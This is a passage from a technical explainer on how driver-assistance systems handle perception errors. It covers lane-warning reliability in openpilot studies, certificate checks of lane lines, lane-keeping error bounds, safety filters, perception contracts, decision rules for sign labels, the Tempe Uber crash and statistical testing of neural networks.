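|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | about 50% | 216 |
| Honda | 79% | 10% | 37 |
| Toyota and Lexus | 46% | 50% | 271 |
| Hyundai | 44% | 54% | 209 |

An episode is a period of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stayed low. A silent second is one in which the dashboard showed the lane as detected while openpilot's confidence was low. When the dashboard status changed during an episode, it usually did so within a second, so missing warnings were a bigger problem than late ones.

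False alarms were also common, since only 30 per cent of the seconds with a "not detected" status were degraded. That share would be lower in ordinary driving, for the reason given in the sign example. If only 1 per cent of seconds were degraded and the status worked equally well, about 3 per cent of "not detected" seconds would be degraded. A "detected" status added little information in these drives, since 92 per cent of "detected" seconds were good, compared with 87 per cent of all seconds.

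The share of time with a warning can also be misleading, because it depends on both how often warnings start and how long they last. Toyota's warnings started about as often on faded markings as on clear ones but seemed to end sooner, which may be why they took up less time. Hyundai's lasted longer on faded markings, with a median of 14 seconds compared with 5 on clear ones.

Drivers were already steering in 78 per cent of the silent seconds, mostly through sharp turns at low speed. In the other 22 per cent, they applied little force to the wheel and the car gave no warning. Yang and colleagues compared these silent seconds with seconds in which drivers also applied little force but openpilot's confidence was adequate. After adjusting for speed, bends and car model, they found that the car's sideways position varied about 60 per cent more in the three seconds after one of these silent seconds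 than after a comparison second. The car moved sideways by more than 50 centimetres in 46 per cent of the silent cases and 6 per cent of the comparison cases.

The drives were selected for difficulty, so neither the 13 per cent nor the 216 silent seconds per hour describes ordinary driving. The comparison of sideways movement is based on only 500 silent seconds, a little over eight minutes. The makes still can't be ranked, for the reasons given earlier.

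The reference is also a vision system observing the same road. The seconds that the model classes as "degraded" closely follow openpilot's confidence, and openpilot may have been unsure when the car's own network was right. Yang and colleagues found in their checks that the status would be somewhat less sensitive than the main estimate if the two systems tend to fail together.

Openpilot also supplied the measurements of sideways position, which are noisier when its confidence is low, so some of the extra movement may be measurement error. Yang and colleagues reply that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings are most reliable. This only partly answers the objection, because openpilot's confidence was low in every silent second, even on clear markings.

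The car's network may detect a problem even when no warning appears, because the software behind the display may wait for several bad frames or use a different threshold. Yang and colleagues suspect that such design choices explain part of the difference between makes. If so, some manufacturers could improve the displayed status without a better network.

### Checking lane lines with ordinary image processing

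Jackson and colleagues keep the monitor simple by separating finding the lane lines from checking them. The lane detector can be as complicated as necessary, but it must supply evidence for its output, and a much simpler program checks that evidence. They call the evidence a certificate, although it is not a mathematical proof like the certificates in the previous section. For lane lines, it consists of the camera image, the two proposed curves and the settings needed to compare them.

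The program first checks that the lines are parallel and about as far apart as local rules require, which is 12 feet (3.66 metres) on an American freeway. It then checks them against the image. It marks edges and bright areas, makes a narrow template in the shape of each proposed line, and slides the template across the image. A line passes if the template matches strongly enough and matches best at the proposed position. If the detector places a line half a metre too far left, the template should match best half a metre to the right of it, so the line would fail.

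Jackson and colleagues ran the program on recordings from cars using openpilot, including a drive on a rainy night. The program caught several wrong lane estimates, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. Some of these errors were hard to see in the camera image but obviously implausible when viewed from above. Jackson and colleagues say their tests were not exhaustive and report no rates of missed errors or false alarms, so the experiment shows only that this kind of check can work on real recordings.

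The program also rejected lines when a driver would have had no doubt about the lane. Cars queuing at a traffic light hid the lines, and in one frame the right-hand line was too faded to match its template. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is more than five frames at 30 frames a second. Jackson and colleagues expect that better code could make it fast enough.

They also tried an image from an online video in which a Tesla nearly hit a concrete barrier, apparently because its software mistook a band of sunlight on the barrier for a lane line. The geometric test rejected its lines. Another false line might look plausible to a camera, so they added a laser scanner that measures whether the line lies on the ground. They tested the combined check on a one-tenth-scale car, with one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, placed so that the two looked like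 a normal lane from the car. The check rejected them.

The lane check has 325 lines of code, compared with 1,072 for the simple lane detector on the model car, and openpilot's neural network is far more complex than either. Jackson and colleagues had proved that a similar check for obstacles was correct, but had not yet done so for this one. Even a flawless version would probably accept an old pair of lane lines in roadworks, as would the simple check on lane width.

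## How should a controller use an output that is usually right?

A runtime monitor catches some bad outputs, but others still reach the controller, along with many that are slightly wrong. The controller's designers have to decide how strongly the car should react to each output and how much error the controller can tolerate.

### A simple lane-keeping loop

Let y(k) be the car's lateral offset at step k, with positive values to the left of the lane's centre. The lane detector makes an error d(k), so it reports y(k) + d(k). At each step, the controller moves the car back by a fraction K of the reported offset:

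y(k+1) = y(k) − K[y(k) + d(k)], with 0 < K < 1

This model ignores the car's heading and tyres. Suppose a step lasts half a second and K is 0.2. If the detector makes no errors and the car starts 1 metre to the left, its next offsets are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 metres.

If the error d is constant, the offset stops changing only when y + d = 0, so the car settles at y = −d. A detector that always reports the car 30 centimetres too far left will leave it 30 centimetres to the right of the centre. Adjusting K changes only how fast the car gets there.

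No controller can remove a constant detector error using the detector's output alone, because the detector reports zero offset when the car is off centre by the amount of that error. More elaborate controllers can remove steady errors that have other causes. In simulations of sharp bends, Lee found that a controller without an estimate of the road's curvature left the car about 0.5 metres off centre, while controllers with one kept the largest error below 2.5 centimetres.

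If the error varies but never exceeds D in either direction, then

|y(k+1)| ≤ (1 − K)|y(k)| + K × D

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the current offset and D. Repeating the step shrinks the influence of the starting position towards zero, so the car eventually stays within D of the centre. No smaller bound is possible, because a constant error of D produces an offset of exactly D.

Independent errors with an average of zero do less harm. If their standard deviation is σ, the variance of the offset settles at the value that satisfies

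Var(y) = (1 − K)² Var(y) + K²σ², which gives Var(y) = σ² × K / (2 − K)

At K = 0.2, the fraction is 0.2 / 1.8, or one ninth, so the standard deviation of the car's position is a third of the detector's. A smaller K would filter out more noise, but the car would recover more slowly from a gust of wind.

Delay makes a high K risky. If the estimate is one step old, the controller keeps correcting an offset that the car has already partly removed. The car overshoots the centre if K is above 0.25, and at K = 1 it swings from side to side without settling. Overshoot also weakens the error bound. At K = 0.5, errors of at most D can push the car 1.67 × D from the centre if they change direction in time with its swings. At K = 0.2, the original bound still holds.

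### From a bound to a requirement

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side. If engineers reserve 0.3 metres for wind, sloping roads and inexact steering, 0.5 metres remain for the lane detector's errors.

A detector that never errs by more than 0.5 metres would meet this requirement, but few are likely to. In the tests by Advani and colleagues described earlier, a recent lane network's average error exceeded 0.75 metres in 14 per cent of frames. The car can tolerate larger errors if they are brief. Starting from the centre, an error of size E that lasts n steps moves the car by E × [1 − (1 − K)ⁿ].

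| Size of error | Offset after 1 step (0.5 s) | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | If the error persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.10 m | 0.18 m | 0.24 m | 0.5 m |
| 1 m | 0.20 m | 0.36 m | 0.49 m | 1 m |
| 2 m | 0.40 m | 0.72 m | 0.98 m | 2 m |

Engineers could therefore allow errors of up to 1 metre for three steps and up to 2 metres for one. They would also have to specify a minimum time between errors, because a second error could start before the car has recovered from the first. None of the lane benchmarks described earlier measures how long an error lasts, so a supplier could not use those scores to show that its detector meets these limits.

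### Errors that grow as the car moves off course

The bound D may not be the same everywhere in the lane. If most training images come from cars near the centre, the detector may be less accurate when the car is close to a line or at an angle to it. Suppose the error is at most R at the centre and can grow by S metres for every metre of offset:

|d| ≤ R + S|y|

If S is less than 1, the car eventually stays within R / (1 − S) of the centre. With R = 0.1 metres and S = 0.5, this bound is 0.2 metres. With S = 0.9, it is 1 metre, which is far enough to put the car outside the lane. If S is 1 or more, the calculation gives no bound, because each deviation can cause an error large enough to sustain or increase it.

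In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result for vehicles with linear equations of motion. They record extra images around each training position, measure how fast the network's error grows with distance, and add a safety margin to get an error bound. They then choose a controller that reacts weakly enough to perception errors to keep the vehicle where the bound holds. As a result, the vehicle follows the planned path less closely.

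They tested the method on camera images from CARLA, a driving simulator, but modelled the vehicle as a point mass rather than a car. The robust controllers kept the vehicle near the training positions. Two standard designs, which ignored how the network's errors grow, steered it away from those positions until perception failed.

The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of S. In Dean and colleagues' model, the vehicle's position alone determines the image, so measurements made in dry weather give no bound for the same road in rain. If S is 0.5 in dry weather but 1.1 in rain, engineers who measured it only in dry weather would expect the car to stay within 0.2 metres of the centre in rain, although it might leave the lane.

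*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) analyses the simpler approach of treating the network's output as true. It derives a limit on how much worse such a controller can perform than one with perfect perception, provided that the network's error stays within a known bound.

*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) describes a method that estimates how uncertain each perceived position is and then searches for a controller that is provably safe despite that uncertainty. If the method overestimates the uncertainty, the search may fail to find such a controller.

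### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the controller and the steering. It passes safe commands unchanged and reduces those that would use up the remaining safety margin too quickly. One common kind uses a control barrier function, whose value stays positive as long as the car is safe. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) extends this method to allow for measurement error.

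In the lane example, the function could be the distance between the car's side and the line. Suppose the filter lets the car move towards the line by at most a quarter of that distance per step. The detector places the car 0.4 metres left of centre, which leaves 0.4 metres to the line. If the controller commands a move 0.1 metres further left to avoid a lorry, a filter that treats the detector's output as exact will allow it. A filter that accounts for errors of up to 0.2 metres must use the smallest possible remaining distance, 0.2 metres, so it limits the move to 0.05 metres.

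If the detector is wrong by 0.5 metres, the car may already be 0.1 metres over the line, and the filter would still let it move further left. Designers could allow for errors of 0.5 metres instead, but the filter would then have to steer the car back whenever the reported offset exceeded 0.3 metres. On many roads, it would often intervene while the car was safely in its lane.

### Perception contracts

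A perception contract lists the outputs a network may give for each true state of the car. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) explain in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* that a contract must meet two conditions. Conformance means the network's outputs always stay within the contract. Correctness means the car stays safe as long as the outputs are within the contract. Engineers can often prove correctness, because it depends only on the controller and the car's motion. They generally have to test conformance on data, because they have no formula for the camera's images.

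For the simple loop, the contract follows from the equation. The table gives the largest error in the harmful direction that the car can tolerate for one step at K = 0.2, under two safety requirements.

| Car's distance from the centre | Error allowed if it must stay within 0.8 m | Error allowed if its offset must never grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 4.0 m | 0 m |
| 0.4 m | 2.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |

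Under the first requirement, the detector must be most accurate near the edge of the lane. The second requirement allows no error at the centre, because any error there would make the offset grow.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues studied this problem using LaneNet, a lane detector, in a simulated electric car on straight roads. They divided offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they used at least 300 images to estimate the network's typical output, including any bias. They calculated how far the output could differ from that value without increasing the car's tracking error, a combined measure of offset and heading.

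In several cells of the finest grid, more than 90 per cent of LaneNet's outputs fell within the provably safe range. Near the centre, the range was too small to cover LaneNet's ordinary errors. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this matters little, since a centred car is in no danger, and suggest a different safety requirement. The same problem arose away from the centre when the offset and heading had opposite effects on the tracking error. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating the 90 per cent as a probability of safety, because the test images may not represent real driving.

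Limiting the test to two-lane roads improved the match because the network's outputs varied less. A supplier could therefore get a better result by narrowing the operational design domain, but the contract would then cover fewer roads.

Miao and colleagues use contracts while the car is driving. The car's true state is unknown, so their program works backwards from the network's output to the states that could have produced it, then gives the controller the most dangerous one. For example, if the network's output places a vehicle 40 metres ahead in fog, but the true distance could be 28 to 45 metres, the controller uses 28 metres.

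Miao and colleagues tested this program on a simulated cruise control system that used LaneNet and a vehicle detector. It prevented a safety violation in 33 of the 45 scenarios in which the original system had caused one. The corrected runs took only 2.8 per cent longer on average, so the program wasn't just stopping the car everywhere. They suspect that in the other 12 scenarios, the true state lay outside the range the program had learned, so it chose the most dangerous state from a set that didn't contain the true one.

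### A vision-only controller at its limit

Lee also used a racing simulator to test how much random error his lane-keeping controller could tolerate. The car drove at 72 km/h in a 4-metre lane on two tracks the network had not been trained on. At each step, he multiplied the measured offset and heading by random factors close to 1. With 2 per cent noise, a measured offset of 50 centimetres would become a value between 49 and 51.

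With full tyre grip, the car completed a lap of track A with up to 1.8 per cent noise but left its lane in a bend at 2.0 per cent. On track B, it completed a lap at 2.2 per cent and failed at 2.3, although the text of the paper gives the limit for that track as 2.0. With grip reduced to 80 per cent, the car failed at 1.8 per cent noise on track A and 2.0 per cent on track B.

These limits seem low partly because the bends were extreme. Taking the tightest, with a radius of about 17 metres, at 72 km/h would require a sideways acceleration of 24 metres per second squared (speed squared divided by radius), more than twice what ordinary road tyres can provide. The controller's method of estimating the road's curvature, described earlier, may also amplify noise.

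The test provides little evidence about steady errors, and it leaves out the kind that a slightly askew camera would cause. It multiplies the offset by a noise factor, so the noise disappears when the detector reports the car in the centre.

### Limits on steering

UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment, limits what a lane-keeping system may do while the driver's hands are on the wheel. In a car, the system may produce a sideways acceleration of at most 3 metres per second squared. The rate at which this acceleration changes, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 metres per second cubed. The driver must also be able to override the system with a force of no more than 50 newtons.

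These limits make a wrong steering command less abrupt, but they don't keep the car in its lane. If a false lane line causes the system to steer as hard as the rules allow, the sideways acceleration reaches its maximum after 0.6 seconds. By then the car has moved only 18 centimetres sideways, but it reaches the real lane line, 0.8 metres away, after about one second. Sato and colleagues give 2.5 seconds as an average driver's reaction time.

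Designers can limit lateral acceleration more tightly on straight roads, where a car rarely needs to steer hard. At a constant 0.5 metres per second squared, the car would take 1.8 seconds to reach the line. The tighter limit gives a driver or monitor more time to react, but also makes it harder for the car to recover from a strong gust.

The limit also determines which bends the system can follow. At 72 km/h, a bend with a radius below about 133 metres requires a lateral acceleration of more than 3 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the smallest radius the system can follow is about 435 metres. On a tighter bend, the car has to slow down or the driver has to steer.

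### Acting on a sign label

The controller has to decide whether to act on a label, because it can't average "30" and "80" as it can average two lane positions. A confusion matrix can help with that decision if engineers also estimate how bad each mistake would be.

In the made-up matrix from the first section, the classifier gave the label "80" to 960 of 1,000 true 80 signs and 6 of 1,000 true 30 signs. If the two signs are equally common, an "80" output is 160 times as likely to come from an 80 sign as from a 30 sign. The car should speed up after a single reading only if driving at 80 in a 30 zone is less than 160 times as bad as driving at 30 in an 80 zone. Near a school, most people would consider it far more than 160 times as bad, so the car should wait for more evidence.

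A "30" output is less reliable than an "80" output. For every 990 correct "30" readings, 38 come from true 80 signs, a ratio of about 26 to 1. But slowing down by mistake usually only delays the car, so the controller should slow the car straight away after a "30" output and raise its speed cautiously after an "80" output.

Engineers can automate this reasoning with a program that treats the true sign as unknown and the label as evidence that is wrong at the rates given in the confusion matrix. The program searches for the rule with the lowest expected loss, or with the highest probability of meeting a safety requirement. In 2021, Apurva Badithela and colleagues showed how to use a confusion matrix to calculate the probability that a car with a given controller meets a formal requirement, such as stopping for a pedestrian.

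These calculations are wrong when the matrix doesn't match the conditions. If errors were independent, two "80" readings in a row would give odds of 160², or 25,600 to 1. But suppose that in rain the classifier misreads 60 of every 1,000 true 30 signs as "80", rather than 6. The odds after two readings are then 256 to 1, a hundredth of the calculated value. As with voting over frames, the second reading adds even less evidence if errors persist from one frame to the next.

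### Persistence and gradual action

A controller can apply this asymmetry simply by requiring more readings before the car speeds up. For example, it could accept a lower limit after two matching readings and a higher one after five. If the system reads a sign five times a second, a car at 108 km/h travels 12 metres during two readings and 30 metres during five. Both delays are within the two seconds that the EU test allows for displaying a new limit.

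The car can also limit the harm by changing speed gradually. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared for a false speed limit and corrects the mistake after three seconds, it loses about 11 km/h. At 4 metres per second squared, it would lose 43 km/h, which could surprise the driver behind.

Once the car has accepted a limit, it has to keep that limit until another sign, a junction or the map indicates a change. This rule handles brief misreadings well, but not missed signs. If a van hides a 30 sign from the camera, the car will keep driving at 50. Designers can make limits expire after a certain distance, but then the car needs a safe default for the road it is on.

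A car that slows down readily is also easier to slow down with a false sign. Ma and colleagues' posters made cars display a limit of 5 km/h, and could probably have produced two such readings easily. The software could require stronger evidence for unlikely changes, such as from 100 to 5, but it must still accept genuine low limits at roadworks and accidents.

### Voting weighted by danger

Several classifiers can also vote on each sign. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three different networks and gave more weight to those that made fewer dangerous mistakes. They rated each possible mistake by multiplying its probability by its severity. Reading a 20 speed limit sign as a 70 had a high severity, while confusing a school crossing sign with a cycle crossing sign had a lower one, because both mean that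 drivers should be careful.

The system adds up the networks' scores for each label and chooses the label with the highest total:

total for label j = w₁p₁ⱼ + w₂p₂ⱼ + w₃p₃ⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is network i's score for label j, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose three networks score the label "70" at 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and the label "20" at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70. With equal weights, "70" wins by 0.52 to 0.48. If the weights are instead 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 because the third network makes far fewer dangerous mistakes, "20" wins by 0.55 to 0.45.

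Gao and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy, reduced the number of severe mistakes and helped against deliberately altered images. The results were worse when they asked ChatGPT to choose the weights instead. The weights are assigned to networks rather than labels, so the vote doesn't favour a label for being safer. If all three networks read a 20 speed-limit sign as a 70, no choice of weights can correct the error. A rule based on how serious each mistake would be could still keep the car slow until it has more evidence.

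### Do two channels multiply reliability?

Two systems that are each wrong once in 1,000 times will both be wrong once in a million times only if their errors are independent.

Two networks can fail together far more often than multiplying their error rates would predict, even if neither influences the other, because some signs are hard for both. This can happen even when only 1 per cent of signs are hard and the networks' errors are independent on any particular sign.

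| Signs | Share of all signs | One network wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Hard | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

Multiplying the overall error rates predicts about 1.2 joint errors per million signs. The actual rate is 100 per million, 83 times as high, and almost all the joint errors are on the hard signs. Networks trained on the same images probably share even more errors.

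In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Jackson and colleagues also note that a second implementation adds less confidence than people often assume.

A backup controller adds even less protection if it relies on the same perception as the main one. Jackson and colleagues describe the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a simpler one, based on the older 747, that can take over if the main one fails. In a car, though, perception is more complicated and error-prone than control, and a backup usually receives the same perception results. If a lane detector follows a tar seam, both controllers will steer towards it.

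A camera and a map share fewer causes of error, but if the map's publisher updates it from other cars' cameras, both can contain the same misreading.

If the car always uses the lower of the two sources' speed limits, it will drive too fast only when both are too high, but it will drive too slowly when either is too low. If each source is too low once in 1,000 signs and the two are rarely wrong together, the car will slow down needlessly about twice in 1,000 signs. Engineers who report only the reduction in dangerous errors leave out these needless slowdowns.

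### Changing labels in the Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was using an experimental automated driving system with radar, laser scanners and cameras. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash, the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, so the collision was not caused by a failure to detect her.

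Over the next few seconds, the system's label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other", but was never pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and often expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane. As a result, it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car, although her successive positions showed her moving across the road.

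The system detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had added a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms, so the car began to slow down only in the last fraction of a second. They had relied on the human operator to intervene. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was also switched off while the test system was driving.

A tracking program can avoid the first problem by storing an object's movement separately from its label. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in half a second, whatever label the classifier assigns. The program can likewise keep tracking a sign whose label changes as the car approaches.

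### Models that output a trajectory directly

Some driving models go straight from camera images to a planned path, without producing separate lane lines or sign labels. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes one built on a language model that also processes images and has about four billion weights. It takes two frames from a front camera, the car's recent motion and a point on the car's route. It returns 25 pairs of acceleration and curvature values for the next 2.5 seconds.

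An engineer can limit these values, for example by rejecting curvatures that would require more grip than the tyres have. But there is no reported lateral offset to compare with the true one, so the bound D has no direct equivalent. Comparing the planned path with a human driver's path doesn't solve this, because several paths may be safe.

Hiratsuka and colleagues tested the model in a simulator on 150 scenes, running each scene twice. The model caused collisions in an average of 34 scenes per run. In 64 per cent of the front collisions that ended safe driving in a run, the model's last plan included no braking.

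They then added a separate vehicle and pedestrian detector and a simple braking rule. If d is the distance to an obstacle on the planned path and c is the speed at which the car is approaching it, the rule calculates the required deceleration:

a = c² / (2g), where g = d − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × c

The rule subtracts 2.5 metres as a stopping gap and allows 0.4 seconds for delay. At a closing speed of 15 metres per second, stopping for an obstacle 50 metres ahead requires a deceleration of 2.7 metres per second squared, which is below the 3 that triggers braking. At 30 metres, it requires 5.2, so the car brakes.

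| Average number of scenes per run | Model alone | With the braking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions caused by the car | 34 | 11 |
| Rear-end collisions by other vehicles | 15 | 24 |
| Car leaves the road | 22.5 | 29 |

The improvement may be smaller on new scenes, because Hiratsuka and colleagues tuned the rule on the same 150 scenes they tested it on. The increase in rear-end collisions is a real drawback of sudden braking, even though the simulator didn't count them as the car's fault. The car also left the road more often, perhaps partly because runs that would have ended in a collision now lasted longer.

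The added detector works because engineers can define and limit the distance to an obstacle. The researchers found no comparable check for steering. When the car left the road, it was typically only 0.67 metres from the mapped route, and it was often as far away in successful runs. An alarm based on that distance would therefore have gone off during normal driving, so they decided not to add one.

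## How should such networks be tested, and how much testing is enough?

The controllers in the previous section rely on figures such as a confusion matrix or a bound on the lane error, which engineers can get only by testing. A test on 10,000 images can support a strong claim or a weak one, depending on how the engineers chose the images and how many different signs the images show.

### Error rates after a clean test

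Suppose a classifier misreads each sign with probability p, and engineers test it on n independent signs without finding an error. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A test on 10,000 signs without an error therefore supports an error rate of at most 3 in 10,000, and supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes about 3 million signs without an error. If the EU's test drive for speed assistance includes 100 limit changes, even a perfect result supports only an error rate of at most 3 per cent.

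Errors raise the limit. One error in n signs gives 4.7/n, two give 6.3/n and five give 10.5/n.

A network's true error rate must be far below the claimed rate for it to be likely to pass a test that allows no errors. If both rates are one in a million, the network has only a 5 per cent chance of classifying 3 million signs without an error. To have a 90 per cent chance, it needs a true error rate of about one in 28 million.

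A large manufacturer can collect images of three million signs from its cars in ordinary use. Checking one label every five seconds would take one person about 4,200 hours, or two and a half working years. Much lower error rates soon become impractical to confirm, because each tenfold reduction requires ten times as many signs.

### Repeated frames of one sign

The formula requires independent trials, but frames of the same sign share its dirt, its light and its background. If there are m frames of each sign, and ρ is the correlation between errors in two frames of one sign, the effective number of trials is roughly

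n(effective) = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

GTSRB's 12,630 test images show about 421 signs, with 30 frames of each. The table gives the upper limit we could put on a network's error rate if it made no errors on these images.

| Correlation between frames | Effective number of trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,630 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 3,238 | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 815 | 0.37% |
| 1 | 421 | 0.71% |

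If a test produces no errors, ρ can't be estimated from it, so the cautious choice is to count signs rather than frames. The reduction is even larger for lane video. An hour at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, but if the paint, light and road surface change only about once a minute, it contains roughly 60 independent cases.

### The mix of conditions

An operational profile gives the share of a car's driving that happens in each condition. Suppose engineers test a classifier on 10,000 signs and deliberately include many in bad weather.

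| Condition | Signs tested | Errors | Error rate | Share of signs, dry region | Share of signs, wet region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 80% | 65% |
| Night | 3,000 | 30 | 1% | 18% | 25% |
| Heavy rain | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 2% | 10% |

The classifier misclassifies 2.35 per cent of the test signs. Engineers estimate its error rate on the road by multiplying the error rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, then adding the results. The estimate is 0.46 per cent in the dry region and 1.3 per cent in the wet one.

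Leaving a condition out of the test can more than double the estimated upper limit on the error rate. If one sign in 200 stands in fog and the test has no foggy images, the classifier might misread every foggy sign, so the upper limit for the dry region has to rise by about half a percentage point. Further testing in clear weather can't reduce that increase.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British Standards Institution (BSI), Hawkins (2025) follows the development of a stop-sign detector. His training data have equal numbers of each sign, but he advises against balancing the final test data this way. He also adds images from the extremes of each weather condition to the final test. Such a set is good at exposing weaknesses, but engineers would have to reweight the results before quoting an error rate for the road.

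### Combinations of conditions

Hawkins lists six features that the test should vary: rain, fog and glare at four levels each, and ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs at three levels each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. To show an error rate below one in 1,000 for each combination, engineers would need to test the network on about 5.2 million signs without an error.

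A covering array is a much shorter list of test cases that includes every pair of levels at least once. These six features have 183 such pairs, and each test case covers 15 of them, so about 20 well-chosen cases are enough. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) uses covering arrays to choose among discrete settings in simulated traffic.

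The shorter list can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. Hawkins partly deals with this by asking experts which combinations are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, and adding images of those, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

### Altered images with a known answer

Labelling is expensive, so engineers often alter an image in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. A slightly darkened photograph of a 50 sign still shows a 50 sign. If they mirror a road image, the correct steering angle reverses direction. They can then check whether the network's outputs for the original and altered images are related as they should be, without labelling either image. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

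The method fails when the alteration destroys the information needed to classify the sign. If a 50 sign is blurred until nobody can read it, its label is no longer reliable, and counting the network's answer as an error is a poor measure of the network's quality. The method also checks only for consistency, which is weaker than correctness, so a network would pass if it read a 50 sign as 80 both before and after darkening.

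### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator lets engineers search for failures systematically. They express a safety requirement as a number, such as the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian during a run. If that distance is 6 metres, the search program changes the pedestrian's path, the light or the car's speed and tries again, keeping the changes that reduce the distance. It stops when it finds a collision or runs out of time.

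Tuncali and colleagues write their requirements in a formal language that can express timing. For example, the perception system must correctly classify another road user within one second of that road user becoming visible to the laser scanner. They apply requirements to both the perception system and the whole car, so the search can find cases where a sensor failure leads to a collision. Checking both matters because the rest of the car tolerates many perception errors.

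Ten collisions found this way don't give a collision rate, because the program was searching for them. A failure that occurs in only one simulator may be an artefact of its graphics or physics, so it is sensible to repeat the search in a second simulator, as *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) does for a pedestrian detector.

### Tests after an update

Every update produces a new network, but the 3 million clean signs are evidence about the old one. Running the stored images through the new network and comparing its labels with the old network's takes less than three hours at 300 images a second.

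Reusing the same test images can make a network look more accurate than it is, though. Suppose engineers train 20 versions that each misread 1 per cent of signs, test them on the same 10,000 signs and keep the best. If the versions' errors are independent, the best version will make only about 81 errors by luck alone, a measured error rate of 0.8 per cent. Engineers may also fix the errors they find by adding similar images to the training data, which improves the test score without necessarily improving performance on the road.

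Hawkins therefore uses one set of images to choose among many candidate networks and another to test the chosen network. People who took no part in developing the network create the second set. If the network were updated many times, even this set would need new images.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the program their tests run, because a line that never ran may contain an undiscovered fault. In 2017, Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed an equivalent for networks called neuron coverage, the share of hidden units that at least one test image activates. In DeepTest, Yuchi Tian and colleagues raised this share with road images they created by combining rotation, scaling, fog and rain.

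The analogy is weak because a network has no separate line for each case. The two-unit network from the section on proofs shows the problem:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), margin = 2h₁ − 3h₂

The input (2, 1) activates both units and gives a correct output with a margin of 3. This one test therefore reaches 100 per cent coverage without a failure. But the counterexample from that section, (1.7, 0.3), activates the same two units, and the network gets it wrong.

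In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage could make a set of tests worse, with fewer defects found, less natural images, and outputs concentrated on fewer labels. Clause 9.2.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, gives a general reason to expect such problems. The structure of ordinary software partly matches the structure of the problem, which makes testing efficient, but most systems that learn from data lack this match.

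### Recorded images and the closed loop

Engineers can test a network on recorded images or let its outputs drive a real or simulated car. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) calls these model-level and system-level testing, and describes model-level testing as ineffective for networks that drive cars. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) treats the two as complementary and says system-level tests focus on problems that arise when components interact.

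The difference matters less for a traffic-sign classifier than for a lane detector, because a wrong sign label barely changes the next image, whereas a wrong lane line can steer the car somewhere the recordings don't show.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) studied 45 networks that steer directly from camera images. It compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in the CARLA simulator. Among the better half of the results, the correlation was only 0.39 in magnitude. Of two networks with similar errors on the recordings, one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of its trips.

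The recordings were part of the problem. In the basic set-up, they came from a forward-facing camera on a car that an automated expert kept on course, so they contained few examples of recovery from a mistake. When Codevilla and colleagues recorded drives with deliberate disturbances, the correlation rose to 0.54. With two extra cameras, one angled 30 degrees to the left and one 30 degrees to the right, it reached 0.77.

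Using average absolute error instead of squared error also helped, raising the correlation with success from 0.39 to 0.61. Adding up errors over several steps brought no further improvement, although a steady bias should do more harm than errors that cancel out.

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested two steering networks in 50 random simulated scenarios. On prepared images, a result was acceptable if the average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In closed-loop tests, where the network steered the simulated car, the car had to stay within about a metre of the lane's centre.

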